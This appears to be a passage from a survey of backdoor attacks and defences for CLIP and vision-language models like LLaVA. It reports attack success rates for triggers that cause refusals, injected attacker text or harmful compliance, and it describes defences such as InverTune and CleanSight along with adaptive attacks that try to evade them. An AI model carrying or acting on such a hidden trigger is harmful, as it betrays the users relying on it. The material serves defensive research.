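InverTune lowered the ASR of BadCLIP from 98.36% to 0.49% and clean accuracy from 58.32% to 55.25%. It reduced the ASRs of the other five attacks to between 0.02% and 1.02%. InverTune also worked on three other image networks, including the vision transformer ViT-B/32, where it left BadCLIP with an ASR of 0.17%. Another repair method, PAR, left an ASR of 1.17% on a ResNet-101 but 76.37% on ViT-B/32, so a repair that works on one network can fail on another.

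The repair depends on finding the target label or one close to it. When Sun and colleagues gave it "agaric" instead of the true target, "mushroom", the ASR of BadCLIP still fell to 0.97%, but with a random label, "bee", it stayed at 78.88%. Raising β from 0.5 to 1.75 increased clean accuracy to 57.00% but also increased the ASR to 10.65%, so a defender who chose β by clean accuracy would get a weaker repair.

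Sun and colleagues tested InverTune against attackers who know how it works and train the backdoor to resist it, and the ASR after repair was at most 0.13%. They also found that error-causing changes computed on the backdoored model no longer worked on the repaired one. Neither test involved searching for a new trigger that works on the repaired model, as Zhu, Liang and Wu did after CleanCLIP, or retraining the repaired model on a few triggered pictures.

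InverTune's first step could serve as a simple test for a residual backdoor. The defender could compute a new adversarial perturbation on the repaired model and check whether the errors still concentrate on the original target. The test wouldn't require the attacker's trigger, and running it on a clean CLIP model would provide a baseline.

Sun and colleagues also ran the last step of the repair with adversarial perturbations aimed at "mushroom" instead of the reconstructed trigger. This left BadCLIP's attack success rate at 33.42%, compared with 0.49% with the reconstructed trigger. Learning to resist perturbations that lead to the target did not fully remove the response to the trigger, so the backdoor and ordinary adversarial weaknesses must work at least partly through different features.

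### When the model answers in sentences

A large vision–language model, such as LLaVA, writes text about a picture. Its image encoder, which in LLaVA-1.5 comes from CLIP, computes features for each part of the picture. A small network called an adapter converts them into visual tokens, which have the same form as the tokens that represent words. The language model receives the visual tokens together with the user's question and writes its answer one token at a time:

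p(answer | x, q) = Π p(oₖ | earlier tokens, x, q)

Here x is the picture, q the question and oₖ the k-th token of the answer.

There is no target class any more, so researchers have to decide what counts as a successful attack. *BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on such models, distinguishes five aims. These are the ASRs on LLaVA-1.5 with about 1% of the training examples poisoned, and for the patch also with 5%:

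| What the trigger should cause | Text trigger, 1% | Overlay, 1% | Patch, 1% | Patch, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed refusal | 100.0% | 97.3% | 0.0% | 99.3% |
| A normal answer followed by the attacker's text | 100.0% | 93.5% | 0.0% | 95.5% |
| Compliance with a harmful request | 99.7% | 95.4% | 32.3% | 97.1% |
| One concept in place of another | 73.0% | 70.2% | 17.1% | 64.8% |
| A description of a different picture | 98.4% | 93.8% | 0.6% | 59.5% |

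The right baseline depends on the attacker's aim. For a fixed sentence, the baseline is zero, because a clean model will practically never write that exact sentence by chance. For harmful requests it is much higher, since LLaVA complied with 35.6% of them before it was poisoned. The poisoned model complied with 32.3% when the patch was present and 26.1% when it was absent, so the 32.3% does not indicate a strong backdoor.

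Attacks with the same ASR can also differ in harm. A model that adds an advertisement to a correct answer and one that refuses to answer could both score 100%, although only the first answers the question. After a defence, a model may leave out the attacker's sentence but still give a wrong answer.

### Text triggers often dominate

In *BackdoorVLM*, a few words in the question were usually a more reliable trigger than a change to the picture. At 1% poisoning, the patch failed completely for two of the five attack goals, while the text trigger always worked. The overlay did nearly as well as text on LLaVA but much worse on Qwen2.5-VL, where it produced the refusal 64.3% of the time and the added text 29.9% of the time.

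Some attacks train the model with a text trigger and an image trigger together. When the attack aimed to make the model refuse, the text trigger alone caused a refusal at least 99.8% of the time on both models, while the image trigger alone never did. A defender who tested only the image trigger would therefore measure an ASR of 0%, even though the backdoor works almost every time. The image trigger sometimes contributed when the attack's aim depended more on the picture. In one attack that replaced a concept in LLaVA's answers, the text trigger alone succeeded 47.7% of the time, and both triggers together succeeded 62.5% of the time.

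Image triggers can still be harmful. With 5% of the examples poisoned, the patch's attack success rate (ASR) for refusals rose from 0.0% to 99.3%. Training only the image encoder also produced a 99.8% ASR, so the attacker doesn't have to change the language model. Text triggers have the clearest advantage when the attacker can poison only a few examples.

### Why filtering the picture may not help

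Blurring and other filters gave mixed results with classifiers. They did worse in Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models*. In a direct comparison, disturbing the pixels more strongly lowered the ASR of a backdoored CLIP model but hardly affected LLaVA. They also tested several filters on LLaVA models trained to write "You have been hacked lol." when the trigger is present. These are the ASRs for VQAv2, a collection of questions about photographs, with their own defence, CleanSight, in the last column:

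| Trigger | No defence | Blur | SampDetox | ZIP | CleanSight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100.00% | 100.00% | 94.53% | 80.47% | 0% |
| Blended | 100.00% | 100.00% | 98.83% | 84.77% | 0% |
| SSBA | 98.83% | 98.44% | 98.05% | 74.22% | 0% |
| WaNet | 100.00% | 99.22% | 95.31% | 7.03% | 0% |
| TrojVLM | 100.00% | 100.00% | 98.44% | 85.94% | 3.14% |
| VLOOD | 100.00% | 100.00% | 99.61% | 95.31% | 0% |

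TrojVLM and VLOOD are attacks made for vision–language models, and both use a patch here.

Whether a filter fails depends partly on the task and the model. ZIP lowered the ASR of WaNet to between 2% and 7% on all four datasets. It also lowered the ASR of the BadNets patch to 34.25% when the task was captioning COCO photos. With another model, InstructBLIP, the ASR after ZIP was between 13% and 28% for three triggers.

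The high ASRs may also be partly due to the high poisoning rate Zhang, Yang and colleagues used. In their main tests, half of the 3,000 training examples carried the trigger, compared with 0.3% in the CLIP experiments of the other three papers. With so many triggered examples, the model may learn to respond to a damaged trigger, or even to damage in general. Comparing LLaVA and CLIP at the same poisoning rate would help separate this effect from the difference between the models.

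Some evidence suggests that the filters themselves can set off the backdoor. With the SSBA backdoor, a filter that mirrors, shrinks and rotates pictures lowered the quality score for captions of clean Flickr8k pictures from 131.52 to 72.38. Zhang, Yang and colleagues examined such drops and found that the models often wrote the attacker's sentence for clean pictures. On VQAv2, the same filter left SSBA with an ASR of 100% and reduced the score for answers about clean pictures from 65.49 to 9.38, probably for the same reason. If so, the ASR of 100% is weak evidence that the trigger survived. It should be compared with the share of filtered clean pictures for which the model writes the attacker's sentence.

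WaNet normally includes training on randomly distorted pictures to keep the backdoor from responding to distortions other than its trigger, but Zhang, Yang and colleagues left this training out. Blurring lowered their WaNet model's VQAv2 score on clean pictures from 68.10 to 27.47, which would fit a backdoor that responds to many kinds of distortion.

### Blocking the trigger inside the language model

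Zhang, Yang and colleagues use attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token influences the next one, to explain why filters fail. In the middle layers, a language model normally gives far more attention to the question than to the picture. When the picture contains a trigger, this reverses, and the extra attention goes to the visual tokens where the trigger is. They call this "stealing" attention from the text.

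CleanSight measures the shift with a ratio:

S = attention to the visual tokens / attention to the question's tokens

S is the attention on the visual tokens divided by the attention on the question. If the visual tokens get 0.2 of the attention and the question gets 0.4, S is 0.5. If a trigger changes these to 0.5 and 0.1, S rises to 5. Each layer has several attention heads, which distribute their attention separately, so CleanSight calculates S for every head in three middle layers. It flags a picture if these ratios are unusually far from the average for 200 clean pictures. It then blocks the flagged picture's high-attention visual tokens in all later layers.

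Across six attacks and four datasets, this left ASRs between 0% and 4.74%. On VQAv2, the score for clean pictures fell by at most 2.9 points. Blocking a random 90% of visual tokens instead left the ASR between 98.83% and 100%, so the choice of tokens matters more than their number. Making the attention to visual tokens uniform also disabled the backdoor, even though the trigger's pixels were unchanged. Both results are stronger evidence for the explanation than the shift in attention alone.

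CleanSight may be less selective than described. In the main tests, it blocked every visual token that received more than 0.0001 of the attention from any head. LLaVA-1.5 divides a picture into 576 tokens, so a head that spread 6% of its attention evenly over the picture would put every token above that limit. When CleanSight skipped the detection step and blocked tokens in every picture, the score for clean pictures fell by 9 to 14 points. The model can still answer many questions because earlier layers have already passed on part of what the picture shows.

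With a limit ten times higher and perfect detection, the ASR was also close to zero, and answers about triggered pictures were almost as good as those about clean ones. The higher limit seems the better choice, although the overlay trigger needed a somewhat lower limit than the others.

An attacker who knows about CleanSight can train the backdoor to keep the attention ratio normal or to spread attention evenly over the picture. Zhang, Yang and colleagues tested three such strategies, each with three triggers. With CleanSight in use, the highest ASR was 7.4%, for SSBA. Hiding the shift in attention sometimes weakened the attack itself, and one strategy reduced the ASR of SSBA to 52.7% without any defence. Like a filter, CleanSight protects the model only while it is in use.
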